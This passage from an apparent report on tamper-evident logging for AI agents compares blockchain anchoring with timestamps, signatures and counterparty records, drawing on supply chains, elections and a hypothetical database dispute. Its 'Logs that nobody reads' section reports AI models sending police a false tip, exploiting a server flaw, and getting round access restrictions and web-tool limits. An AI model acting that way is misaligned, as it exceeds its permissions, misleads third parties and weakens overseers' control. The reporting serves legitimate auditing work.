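A hardware security module stores a private key and signs on request without revealing the key. An intruder who breaks into the recorder can use the module during the break-in but can't steal the key. With a module, if the intruder in the timeline had lost access on day 12, the doubtful period would have been two days instead of 30. If the module also counted its signatures, a count higher than the number of log entries would suggest that somebody had signed extra entries.

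DigiNotar had such modules, but its keys were active so that the servers could sign automatically. The intruder used them to issue certificates without extracting any keys.

Another approach is to split a key into shares, so that signing requires several people or machines. Suppose there are three shares, any two of which can sign, and each has an independent 5% chance of being stolen each year. The chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The thefts would not be independent if one administrator managed all three machines. Requiring all three shares would protect better against theft, but losing one share would then stop all signing, a problem that has already spoiled an election.

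Neither method stops an authorised insider. The engineer at the supplier types the approval at 14:05, the recorder includes it in the 15:00 batch, and the module signs the batch as usual. If the key is split into three pieces, the people holding them see only a hash and have no reason to refuse. Nikon's camera failed in the same way when it signed a picture from another source.

A share would provide a real check if someone outside the supplier held it and examined what they were signing. The customer could hold one share of the approval key and sign only after confirming with the employee. But a customer that regretted the deletion could then refuse to sign a genuine approval, so the gateway should require the complete signature before letting the agent act.

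## Blockchain records in supply chains and elections

Food companies, diamond dealers and election officials were putting records on blockchains years before anyone proposed doing so for AI agents. Like the supplier's log, these records described things outside the ledger, such as a crate of lettuce, a gemstone or a pile of ballot papers. Most people who relied on the records had not seen those things.

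### Food, diamonds and tin

IBM Food Trust opened to the food industry in 2018 and ran on a private blockchain that only member companies could use. A farm recorded that it had packed lettuce under a lot number, a warehouse recorded receiving the lot, and a shop recorded its delivery. Usually, a label on the case linked these entries to the actual lettuce.

Before the launch, Walmart tested IBM's system by tracing a packet of sliced mangoes back to its farm. This took almost seven days with Walmart's existing records and 2.2 seconds with the new ones. The test measured how fast Walmart could find a record, but not whether the mangoes had come from the farm named in it.

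Everledger, which started in 2015, recorded diamonds. Each entry held about 40 details of a stone, including its measurements and the serial number that laboratories often laser-engrave on its edge. A buyer could read the number under a magnifier and look up the entry.

Park, Specter and colleagues point out in *Going from bad to worse*, a 2021 paper mainly about elections, that both schemes need companies to make claims on the blockchain about things in the real world. Such claims can be wrong even if nobody alters the record. In 2021 the Gemological Institute of America, which grades diamonds, warned that it was receiving laboratory-grown stones with forged engravings that copied the numbers of natural diamonds. A buyer who looked up one of these numbers would have found a genuine entry for a different stone. The institute discovered the swaps by testing the stones.

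In central Africa, a scheme called ITSCI tags bags of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore to show that they come from approved mines. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that in some areas it had visited, up to 90% of the minerals did not come from approved mines. ITSCI rejected the findings. The scheme did not depend on a blockchain, but a blockchain would not have prevented the alleged fraud, in which people attached genuine tags to bags of ore from unapproved mines.

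Neither blockchain business became the industry standard its founders had hoped for. IBM made Food Trust part of a wider package of supply-chain software. Everledger ran short of money, and its Australian company went into administration in 2023.

### TradeLens and the companies that stayed away

IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced TradeLens in 2018 as a shared record of container shipments. Ports, carriers and customs offices would report events, such as a container's arrival at a terminal, and exchange documents that they had previously sent by email or on paper.

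TradeLens needed much of its data from Maersk's competitors, which were at first reluctant to join a platform that Maersk partly controlled. An IBM manager admitted in October 2018 that without other carriers there would be no product. Several large carriers, including MSC and CMA CGM, joined in 2019. But in November 2022 IBM and Maersk announced that they would close TradeLens, and it went offline in early 2023. Maersk said the platform worked but had not achieved the full industry collaboration it needed to be commercially viable.

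TradeLens's closure shows how hard it can be to get companies to contribute to a record that a competitor runs. The owners did not blame false data, and the closure is not evidence that the records were inaccurate. A supplier that anchors its own log on Bitcoin does not need other companies to join, but it would have the same trouble recruiting them if it asked them to sign receipts for its agent's actions.

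### Fewer disputed invoices at Walmart Canada

One blockchain scheme does seem to have made records more accurate. Walmart Canada hires about 70 trucking companies, and it used to dispute more than 70% of their invoices. Walmart and the truckers kept separate delivery records and often disagreed about details such as waiting time and fuel. Walmart Canada and the technology company DLT Labs built a shared system on a private blockchain. Kate Vitasek and co-authors from both companies wrote in 2022 that fewer than 1% of invoices still had discrepancies.

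The companies have an interest in that figure, but the explanation is plausible. The system collected data from both sides during the delivery, compared it at each step and calculated the invoice by rules they had agreed on. If a driver and a warehouse recorded different arrival times, they found out that day instead of weeks later. The improvement came from comparing records early, which a conventional database that both sides trusted could probably have done too.

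In the database dispute, the equivalent would be for the customer's own software to confirm the approval before the agent acted on it.

### Votes as coins

Enthusiasts have also proposed holding elections on blockchains. In 2020 Changpeng Zhao, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, predicted that a blockchain voting app would give immediate results that nobody could question. Vitalik Buterin agreed with the general direction but warned that people often underestimate the technical difficulties.

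Park and colleagues examine a simple version of blockchain voting. The election office sends one digital coin to each registered voter, who votes by sending it to a candidate. After the polls close, anyone can read the blockchain and count each candidate's coins.

If people voted by sending a coin to a candidate on a public blockchain, the count would be easy to check, but the election would still be insecure. Everybody could see how each key had voted, so voters could prove their choice to someone who had bribed or threatened them. An attacker could flood the network with transactions just before the deadline, raising fees and keeping other people's votes out. A thief with a voter's key could vote in that person's name. Malware on a voter's phone could send the coin to the wrong candidate while the screen showed the right one.

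More advanced cryptography can hide who received each coin, but it can't stop voters from revealing who received theirs. A private blockchain would avoid the public fees, but an attacker would have fewer computers to compromise, and they may all run the same software. If the public can't read the blockchain, voters can't check the count.

Park and colleagues conclude that a blockchain could at most serve as a public bulletin board, a list that everyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite. Election systems have simpler ways to provide one, such as an ordinary database. A blockchain also makes urgent repairs slower because no single organisation can update every computer. Park and colleagues cite a tracker showing that in 2020, 27% of the Bitcoin network was still vulnerable to a flaw from 2018.

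In *Surprise, blockchains won't fix Internet voting*, the internet engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2023), describes a weakness of hosting the bulletin board on an ordinary website. Dishonest officials could leave Alice's vote off the real board and show her a special copy that included it, just as the operator of a transparency log might. He proposes broadcasting the board's hash on television or printing it in a newspaper, much as Surety did with its timestamps. Officials already run the election and can address the whole public at once, so they don't need thousands of anonymous computers to agree on the hash.

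### Software independence

A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Ronald Rivest, who co-wrote *Going from bad to worse*, and John Wack developed this definition.

A machine that counts paper ballots can meet the definition, because if malware makes it report the wrong winner, officials can discover this by counting the paper by hand. A phone app that records votes only electronically does not meet it. Malware can change a vote before the app encrypts it. Every later check, including the blockchain's, would then pass, and officials would have no other record of the voter's choice to compare.

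According to Park and colleagues, a voting system must record each vote as the voter intended, collect it as recorded, and count it as collected. A public bulletin board can help with collection and counting. A paper ballot also covers recording, because a voter can read it before putting it in the box.

Paper ballots are also slow to tamper with, because changing a million of them means physically handling each one. One flaw in a phone's software might affect millions of votes. Park and colleagues report that an unknown flaw in Android cost roughly $60,000 in 2012, and they allow 100 times that amount, or $6 million, for turning it into a working attack. That is less than 1% of the about $768 million that one candidate's campaign spent in the 2016 US presidential election.

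Software independence is not enough if nobody checks the paper ballots. Park and colleagues compare holding an auditable election without auditing it to collecting credit card receipts without checking them against the bill. Officials should therefore check a sample of the ballots after every election, even if nobody has complained.

Somebody who finds an error must also be able to prove it to others, which Park and colleagues call contestability. *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a 2026 Princeton CITP statement by 21 computer scientists, explains why this is hard to achieve online. Some systems let voters use a second app to check that the first one recorded their vote correctly. If the check fails, the voter knows that something is wrong but can't prove it to the election office. Officials can't cancel an election just because a few people say that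 an app recorded their votes incorrectly, since those people might be lying.

The customer's employee in the database dispute is in a similar position. If the supplier invented the approval, the employee will know as soon as they see the log, but they cannot use the log to prove it to the court.

### Voatz and Moscow

West Virginia let some overseas voters, mainly military personnel, use a blockchain-based phone app called Voatz in the 2018 midterm elections. In 2020 Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of MIT reverse-engineered the app. Votes went from the phone to the company's server before anything reached a blockchain, so an attacker who controlled either the phone or the server could change or block them. Someone watching the network could also infer a person's vote from the size of the encrypted message. Park and colleagues add that neither voters nor officials would have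 noticed these attacks.

Voatz objected that the researchers had studied an old version of the app and had never connected it to the real servers. Trail of Bits then audited the system with the company's cooperation and confirmed the vulnerabilities. The researchers showed that attacks were possible but did not find that anyone had changed votes in 2018.

Moscow offered blockchain-based internet voting in its September 2019 city council election. The city published some of the code and invited researchers to attack it. Pierrick Gaudry found the encryption keys so short that he could calculate the private keys in minutes. The city lengthened the encryption keys, and Gaudry and Alexander Golovnev found a second flaw that could reveal how many votes a candidate had received. Park and colleagues say the city seems to have largely ignored the second report, but Gaudry and Golovnev wrote that the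 developers fixed both problems.

The flaws in Moscow's voting system were in the encryption, not the blockchain. But if officials publish weakly encrypted votes on a permanent ledger, anyone can copy them and decrypt them later, when it is too late to correct the mistake.

### Guatemala's timestamped tally sheets

In Guatemala's 2023 election, citizens voted on paper, and the Supreme Electoral Tribunal timestamped images of the vote counts on Bitcoin. This is much closer to anchoring an AI log than holding an election on a blockchain would be.

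At each of 24,427 polling stations, volunteers counted the ballots in front of agents from rival parties and wrote the totals on a tally sheet. The agents could photograph the sheet and receive a certified copy. The tribunal scanned the sheets, timestamped a hash of each image with OpenTimestamps, and published the images online. Clerks typed in the totals for a preliminary result, while local boards added up the official result separately.

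Simple Proof supplied the timestamping technology, and ITZDATA installed it. Rafael Cordon co-founded Simple Proof and also leads ITZDATA. He writes in *Protecting Guatemalan elections from AI fraud with Bitcoin Blockchain solution* (Cordon, 2024) that the system protected 150,000 images. This is consistent with the number of polling stations, each of which handled up to five elections in June and a presidential run-off in August, for a total of about 147,000 tally sheets. According to Cordon, the tribunal was worried that somebody would use AI to forge a tally sheet and then accuse the tribunal of fraud.

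The timestamps were well suited to some accusations and irrelevant to others.

| Accusation | What a timestamped image could contribute |
|---|---|
| The tribunal replaced an image after publishing it | The new image would not match the original hash |
| Someone is circulating a forged sheet | The forgery would not match the tribunal's timestamped image for that polling station |
| Someone altered a paper sheet months later | The image would show what it said when the tribunal scanned it |
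| Someone swapped a sheet before the scan | Nothing, but the party agents' copies could reveal it |
| The volunteers miscounted | Nothing, but officials could recount the ballots |
| A clerk typed the wrong total | The image would show the correct total, with or without a timestamp |
| The sheets were legally invalid | Nothing |

OpenTimestamps accepts hashes from anyone, so a forger could get a valid timestamp for a fake sheet. To identify a forgery, a citizen needs to know which images the tribunal itself timestamped. The tribunal's website was important because it linked each polling station to an image and its proof. Bitcoin Magazine's *How the Bitcoin Blockchain Is Fighting Fraud In Guatemala’s Presidential Elections*, which is favorable to the provider, says the timestamps can't show whether a tally sheet is valid, and that citizens still have to trust the tribunal for this.

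### What the observers concluded

Observers found that the preliminary results were accurate. The Organization of American States (OAS) reported that the preliminary results from June matched both its own figures and a parallel count run by a Guatemalan observation mission.

The EU Election Observation Mission's *Guatemala 2023 Final Report* (2023) found that the results system had increased transparency and public trust. According to the report, most parties accepted the blockchain backup, but UNE, whose candidate Sandra Torres lost the run-off, claimed without evidence that someone had used the backup to tamper with the preliminary results.

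The EU mission also criticised the tribunal for not publishing the tender documents or any findings from the two promised security audits of the results system. Citizens could check that the preliminary total included the sheet from their own polling station, but could not trace that sheet into the official total because the tribunal did not break down the official results by polling station. The timestamps protected images of the sheets behind the preliminary results, which had no legal force, but did not protect the separate official tally.

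Cordon says that both the OAS and EU missions praised the timestamping. A Simple Proof flyer quotes an observation mission that highlighted the use of blockchain to preserve the tally sheets. The EU report describes the timestamping favourably but does not say that it exposed or prevented any tampering.

Cordon also describes Fiscal Digital, an independent citizens' audit, as a result of the backup. Volunteers read the published images on their phones and retyped the totals for small payments in bitcoin. Azpuru and Pinto (2025) report in *Preserving Elections in Guatemala* that 1,763 people took part and that the project helped verify all the published sheets. But volunteers needed only the images to do this. They could use the timestamps to check that the tribunal had not replaced an image while they were working, which would have mattered if anyone had accused it of doing so.

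### The dispute that followed

Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, unexpectedly came second in June and reached the run-off. Other parties challenged the June count in court, and the Constitutional Court ordered a review. From 4 to 6 July, local boards and party representatives checked the challenged paper tally sheets, and some boards checked every sheet. This settled that part of the dispute, and observers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Political parties, justice system meddled in Guatemalan election, observers say* (2023) found the results "almost identical to the preliminary results".

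Arévalo won the run-off on 20 August with 61% of the valid votes. UNE filed a complaint alleging fraud in the data processing. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Candidate who lost Guatemala’s presidential election files complaint alleging voter fraud* (2023), UNE's lawyer pointed to 164 polling stations with two tally sheets each. The tribunal replied that these stations were supposed to have two because they had also held a municipal election that day. Timestamps could show that both sheets existed, but explaining why there were two required knowing the election calendar.

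UNE also said that party monitors had not received copies of the tally sheets. EU observers watched 51 counts that day and, at 50 of them, saw UNE's agents photograph the sheet and receive a copy.

In one case, a timestamp caused an argument. UNE posted a screenshot of a tally sheet that the tribunal seemed to have timestamped before the polls closed. Bitcoin Magazine explains that the screenshot showed the time in a time zone an hour behind local time. A citizen looked up the same sheet and posted the correct local time. The magazine counts this as a success for Bitcoin because anyone could check the claim, but UNE could not have made this mistake without the timestamp. Bitcoin's block times can also be about an hour early, so the screenshot would have been weak evidence of fraud even in the right time zone.

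The magazine also suggests that citizens could look for sheets with unusually late timestamps. It assumes that scanning and timestamping a sheet should take no more than an hour after voting ends. In August the tribunal published over 99% of the sheets within two hours. In June, however, when the volunteers had five elections to count, EU observers described publication as slow but constant. A late timestamp might therefore mean only that tired volunteers took longer to count.

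On 29 September, prosecutors hostile to Arévalo raided the tribunal and seized 160 boxes containing about 125,000 electoral records. The EU mission accused them of tampering with sensitive election material. The timestamps could have been useful if somebody had altered a seized sheet and presented it as the original, because the tribunal could have produced an image whose hash was on Bitcoin before the raid. The sources do not describe anyone attempting such a substitution, and the copies held by parties and volunteers would also have exposed it.

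A timestamp can show that a record has not changed since it was stamped, but that would not have settled the prosecutors' main arguments. They alleged that Arévalo's party had forged signatures when it registered years earlier. On 8 December, according to Confidencial (2023), they declared the electoral records void on the grounds that the tribunal had not properly authorised them.

They also said that somebody had manipulated the preliminary results. *Without Authority or Proof, Guatemalan AG Asserts Arévalo’s Election is “Null”* (Gressier and Sanz, 2023) replies that officials certified the result after reviewing the paper records, that a business association did its own recount, and that three international missions validated the outcome. The article does not mention the timestamps.

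El Observador's *Se ha impedido el golpe de Estado del Pacto de Impunidad* (2024) reports that Congress removed the immunity of four of the tribunal's magistrates on 30 November so that prosecutors could investigate whether they had overpaid for the results system. The magistrates left the country the next day.

Arévalo nevertheless took office in January 2024. Azpuru and Pinto credit a broad defence of the election, in which volunteers posted photographs of their own tally sheets, observers checked the count, Indigenous organisations led 106 days of protests, and foreign governments imposed sanctions. They also mention that blockchain technology protected the published sheets, but give this much less weight.

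Cordon says that the timestamps helped rebut doubts raised by parties unhappy with the result. He gives no examples, and Bitcoin Magazine describes only one, the screenshot. UNE and the prosecutors continued to allege fraud after the timestamps, the paper review and the observers had all contradicted them, although the outcry could have been much bigger without Bitcoin, as the magazine argues. Rescorla had warned earlier that year that many election disputes aren't technical, and that people often decide whom to believe on other grounds.

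### Screven County

Screven County, Georgia, timestamped its November 2024 results on Bitcoin, also with Simple Proof. Peach Pundit's *Can Blockchain Secure Our Elections?* says it was the first US county to do so and gives the block number, 869,047. The county computed the results file's hash itself, so it did not have to send Simple Proof the file.

The county's elections supervisor, Stacey Scott, said this made the results "tamper-proof". That is fair about later changes to the file, but officials still have to check its totals against the ballots. Peach Pundit, which strongly supports the project, reports no dispute in which anyone needed the timestamp. Scott thought it built trust among voters, but the article cites no survey or other evidence of this.

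The project also added little to what the public could already check. Newspapers, candidates and state officials usually have a county's results within hours, so if the county later changed its file, their copies would no longer match it. A timestamp is more valuable for a record that only one organisation holds, as is the case with most AI logs.

### From tally sheets to AI logs

In Guatemala, the timestamp was the last and smallest piece of evidence. It supplemented ballots that voters had marked themselves, counts that rival parties had watched, and certified copies held by other people. A supplier that anchors its agent's log has a timestamp but may have no other evidence to support the log.

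By Rivest and Wack's definition, an AI log is software-independent if any false record caused by a fault in the recorder, or by a deliberate change to it, can be detected. In the database dispute, the deletion passes this test if the hosting company keeps its own record of it, but the approval fails if it exists only in the supplier's log. An agent's changes to files on its operator's own server often fail too, because no outsider holds an independent record comparable to a paper ballot.

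Missing records are also much easier to detect in elections, because officials fix the list of polling stations before anyone votes, so everybody knows how many tally sheets to expect. If Guatemala had published only 24,426 sheets for the presidential election, someone could have worked out which polling station's sheet was missing. There is no such list for an agent that decides what to do as it goes along. But some agents have predictable duties, such as sending one payment to each of 500 employees every month, and a verifier could check their logs for missing records in the same way.

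The auditors in Guatemala were volunteers who cared who became president, and the tribunal put every sheet online for them. An AI log may contain customers' secrets, so its operator usually can't publish it, and few strangers would want to read it anyway. The operator and its customers therefore have to decide who will check the log and give that person access.

In other ways an AI log is easier to protect than a vote. Park and colleagues explain that banking and retail can tolerate some fraud because merchants, banks and insurers absorb the losses, but insurance can't undo a stolen election. Many disputes about AI agents are more like bank fraud, since a supplier can restore a database from a backup or pay compensation. Its customers may therefore reasonably accept evidence that would be too weak for a presidential election. This doesn't apply to an agent whose mistakes could kill people.

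AI logs also don't need a secret ballot. Voting systems must prevent voters from proving how they voted, because otherwise someone could buy or force their votes, so they can't offer the most obvious protection, a signed receipt showing what the system recorded. The supplier's system, by contrast, can send the customer's employee a signed receipt for every approval, naming the database, the action and the time, with a copy to the employee's manager. If a receipt arrives for an approval the employee never gave, the customer can object at 14:02, before anyone knows that the database is gone.

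## Deciding whether to anchor, and auditing an anchored log

Before an operator starts anchoring, it should work out what dispute it expects, who might cheat, and which of the six claims about a record the other side would contest. It can then choose the cheapest method that settles that claim. In the database dispute, for example, signed receipts from the supplier for approvals do more to settle the matter than an anchor could.

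Evidence is convincing only if the suspected person or company could not have produced it alone. A copy held by the audit team is enough against a dishonest engineer. If the customer suspects the whole company, the copy has to be somewhere the company doesn't control.

| Contested claim | Usually the cheapest method | When a public ledger is better |
|---|---|---|
| The record existed by a given time | A token from a time-stamping authority (TSA) | The parties may not accept the same TSA |
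| It has not changed since | The same token, plus the stored record | As above |
| It is the only version | Hourly roots sent to the other party or an agreed auditor | The operator doesn't yet know who will need to check |
| It omits nothing | Counterparty records, and a gateway with the only credentials | Never |
| It comes from the party named | That person's own signature | Never |
| It is true | Records from someone else who saw the event | Never |

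Brömme suggests that operators commit routine messages in periodic batches and anchor important events, such as human approvals and data transfers, immediately or one by one.

### An internal audit

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to pay invoices, and the retailer's internal auditors want to check that a manager approved each large payment. The auditors trust the company as a whole but worry that an engineer, a manager or the agent might edit the log to hide a mistake, so they mainly need to know whether the log has changed.

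The retailer should use a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite, as Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend for internal audits. Amazon's cloud storage, for example, has a mode in which even the account's root user can't delete a file before a set date. The recorder should email the auditors the latest hash and the number of entries every day. The auditors can find unlogged payments by checking the log against the bank statement. A ledger would add almost nothing, because the auditors already trust the emails in their own mailbox. If the retailer later expects a regulator to doubt the whole company, it can add a daily TSA token.

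### Two firms with an agreed auditor

Suppose the supplier and the customer are writing their contract before anything has gone wrong. The customer worries that the supplier will invent approvals, and the supplier worries that the customer will deny real ones. In a dispute, they would argue mainly about who gave an approval and whether it came before the agent acted.

The contract should require the employee to sign each important approval with a key that only the employee controls. The gateway then sends the approval's hash to the auditor and waits for a signed, timestamped reply before it releases the command. The auditor keeps one numbered list of everything the supplier submits, including its hourly roots, so a second root for the same hour would stand out. The companies don't need a ledger. If either fears that the auditor might collude with the other, the gateway can also require a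 token from an independent timestamping authority.

### Strangers in different countries

A Vietnamese firm runs an agent that tests software for security flaws. It has 300 clients in 40 countries, most of whom found it through an online marketplace. In March the agent tests a payment app for a Brazilian client and reports no problems. In June thieves exploit a flaw in the app. The client suspects that the agent never ran the relevant test and that the firm wrote the test log after hearing about the theft.

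The ledger is the better choice here. The client contests whether the log existed in March, so a timestamp accurate to within a few hours is enough. In March the firm could not know which client would complain, or which TSA that client's court would accept. The client may suspect a Vietnamese TSA of favouring a local company, and the EU's legal presumption for qualified timestamps does not bind courts in Brazil or Vietnam.

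The firm should name its ledger account in its marketplace profile before it takes on clients, to rule out rival logs. Posting hourly roots to a rollup would cost about $20 a year at the fees assumed earlier.

The anchor would not show that the agent ran the test. The client could look for the test's traffic in its own server logs, or run the same test on the March version of the app. If the firm had only ten clients, and all of them would accept the same TSA, it should use that TSA instead of a public ledger.

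### Seven steps for the auditor

The auditor should first establish which account or log counts. Otherwise the supplier could hand over a flawless log from a second account, and every later check would pass.

| Step | What a failure looks like | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the authoritative account or log | The supplier named it only after the dispute began | That the supplier has no other accounts |
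| 2. Check the proofs and times | The record doesn't lead to the root, or the root is too late | When the recorder wrote the entry, or whether it is true |
| 3. Look for gaps and late anchors | A missing number, a broken link or an unexplained delay | That every action got a number |
| 4. Search for rival logs | Two roots for one hour, or a proof of the wrong length | That no rival exists under an unknown name |
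| 5. Reconcile with counterparty records | The host recorded an action that the log lacks, or the reverse | Anything about actions that no outsider saw |
| 6. Examine the recorder | Altered code, unexplained staff access or a route around the gateway | That nobody tampered without leaving a trace |
| 7. Test the keys' history | Signatures after a theft, or more signatures than entries | That authorised staff used the key honestly |

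### The steps applied to the database dispute

Suppose the supplier anchors hourly on a rollup, and its recorder signs every entry with a key in a hardware module. The log for the disputed hour has 100 entries. The approval is entry 41, the deletion is entry 42 and a confirmation email is entry 43.

The expert identifies the publishing account from the signed contract rather than relying on the supplier's lawyer. The approval's proof has the right length and leads to the root that the account published at 15:00. If the log follows Sharif's draft format, the approval may also have a field declaring that the recorder wrote it before the action ran. The draft forbids false declarations, but its verification procedure checks only whether the declared value is allowed for that kind of record. The expert therefore looks for an outside timestamp from before 14:03 and finds none.

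The supplier should have published 8,760 roots over the past year, and all of them are there. The three late ones coincide with an outage that also delayed other users. Under Sharif's draft, the expert would also look for sessions without a closing record, since the last entries before a crash may be missing.

The expert finds no rival logs after looking for a second root for the same hour, other copies of the supplier's contract program, and accounts that received money from the supplier's declared account. The court can also order the supplier to disclose what it paid in ledger fees, although a free service such as OpenTimestamps would leave no payment to find. If the supplier had used a SCITT service, the expert could replay the service's log and repeat the checks on each statement. Birkholz and colleagues require such services to give auditors enough information to do this.

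The hosting company recorded one deletion at 14:03, made with the gateway's credential, which matches the log. The employee's login session was open at 14:01. The customer's archive contains no approval, but its absence proves little.

The expert then examines the recorder, a gateway that belongs to the supplier. Sharif's draft says an independent recording component, such as a gateway, has "no incentive to omit or alter records". That may be true when another company runs the gateway, but not necessarily when the supplier does. The cloud company that hosts the gateway kept its own login records, which show that an engineer was connected to it from 14:04 to 14:07. The supplier says the engineer was responding to an alert about the deletion.

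The hardware module made 102 signatures during the hour, two more than the number of entries. Inserting an approval would produce this difference. The deletion and the email would originally have been entries 41 and 42. After inserting the approval, the engineer would have had to renumber and re-sign both, leaving two discarded signatures. A crash and an automatic retry could also explain the difference, so the expert asks for the recorder's error reports.

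Every check of the anchor passed. The court can be confident that the approval entry existed by 15:00, but the cloud company's login list and the signature count are good reasons to doubt that the entry existed at 14:03.

### Logs that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form to say that it might have information about the case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

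The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after it was sent. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

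A counterparty record therefore existed all along, but nobody knew to look for it. Anchoring Anthropic's transcript in July would not have shortened the delay, because neither side doubted the record once they found it. An automatic alert whenever a model submitted a form to a police website could have brought the tip to someone's attention the same day.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and three others. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic says the cases it has identified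 had minimal impact, and it has cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

Even a deliberate search can miss part of the record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found no other incident as serious.

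An auditor should ask for a complete list of the log batches and check that the search covered each one. A published series of roots can provide this list, as can an ordinary inventory if the auditor trusts it.

The format of a log affects how easily an investigator can search it. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the safety check on a dangerous command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, of which only one was relevant, while a search of their structured records returned only the relevant one. They wrote both the logs and the searches, so real investigations may show a smaller difference.

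They also suggest that operators deposit money on a ledger for anyone who proves fraud to claim. This could reward people for finding two roots for the same hour, but it would not work for an invented approval because of the oracle problem.

### What EU law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help providers and users monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

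The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Sharif's draft still gives the old date. An agent that manages customers' databases would probably not count as high-risk.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. An operator worried about contract claims should usually keep its logs longer, because customers often have years to sue.

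Under Article 73, providers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and sooner in some severe cases. A provider that never reads its logs may become aware very late. Brömme proposes hashing and anchoring the reports of log checks too, which would make it harder for an operator to invent a history of regular checks.

The legal presumption for qualified timestamps comes from a separate regulation, eIDAS, and covers both the time and the integrity of the data. If the supplier had a qualified token for its 15:00 root, the customer would have to produce evidence that the time was wrong.

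A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of records in qualified electronic ledgers, which must be run by approved trust service providers. No approved provider runs Bitcoin or Ethereum, so an anchor on either gets no presumption. A court can't reject the anchor merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the supplier may need an expert to explain it. For a dispute within the EU, a qualified timestamp is therefore usually the better choice.

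### Blockchain evidence in court

Courts have accepted blockchain evidence for limited purposes. In 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China heard a copyright claim about an article that another company had copied onto its website. An evidence service had automatically captured the webpage and its source code and put a hash of them on the Bitcoin and Factom blockchains. The court checked that the service was independent of the claimant, examined how it had captured the page, and confirmed that the hashes matched before awarding the claimant 4,000 yuan.

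The evidence service, unlike a supplier's recorder, had no stake in the case, and it could see the public webpage for itself.

China's Supreme People's Court addressed false entries in its 2021 rules for online litigation. If a technical check shows that data matches its blockchain record, a court may accept that nobody has altered the data since it was recorded, unless there is evidence to the contrary. But if the other side gives reasons to think the data was false before it went onto the blockchain, the court must examine where the data came from and how the party created and stored it. In the database dispute, the engineer's login at 14:04 would be a good reason.

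In March 2025 a court in Marseille relied on blockchain timestamps of fashion designs when it decided that the company AZ Factory owned the copyright. The timestamps dated from 2021, long before the lawsuit, so the company was unlikely to have made the designs up for the case.

Under Vermont law, courts presume that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic and correctly dated. The law expressly excludes the truth of the record's contents from this presumption.

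### Deleting personal data

An approval record contains personal data, such as the employee's name and what they did at 14:01. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in some cases lets people require a company to erase data about them. Even if the supplier deletes its log, it can't delete a hash from Bitcoin.

A hash may count as personal data if someone can use it to learn about a person. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the EU's data protection authorities advised against putting personal data on a blockchain when doing so conflicts with data protection principles. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that data with names replaced by codes may be personal data for a company that can identify the people, but not for a recipient that can't. By that reasoning, the hash of an approval could be personal data for the supplier while it has the log, but not for a stranger who has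 only the hash.

The same hash serves as evidence, but it can also be used to test guesses about the record. If the supplier mixed a secret random value into each record's hash, it can delete that value along with the record. The hash then reveals nothing useful, but it stays in the Merkle tree, so the expert can still verify the other 99 entries. However, the supplier can no longer prove what the deleted record contained.

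Bindschaedler and colleagues say that erasing an encrypted event requires destroying or replacing its epoch key, and they don't claim that this always satisfies the GDPR. But the recorder could recreate a destroyed epoch key while it has the master secret, and destroying that secret would make every other event unreadable too, unless the supplier re-encrypted them first. A separate random key for each event would be safer. Deleting that key would make every encrypted copy of the event unreadable, including the customer's.

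The GDPR lets a company keep data that it needs for legal claims or to meet a legal duty, so the supplier could refuse the employee's request to erase the approval record while the court was considering it. After the case, the supplier may have to delete the record and its random value.
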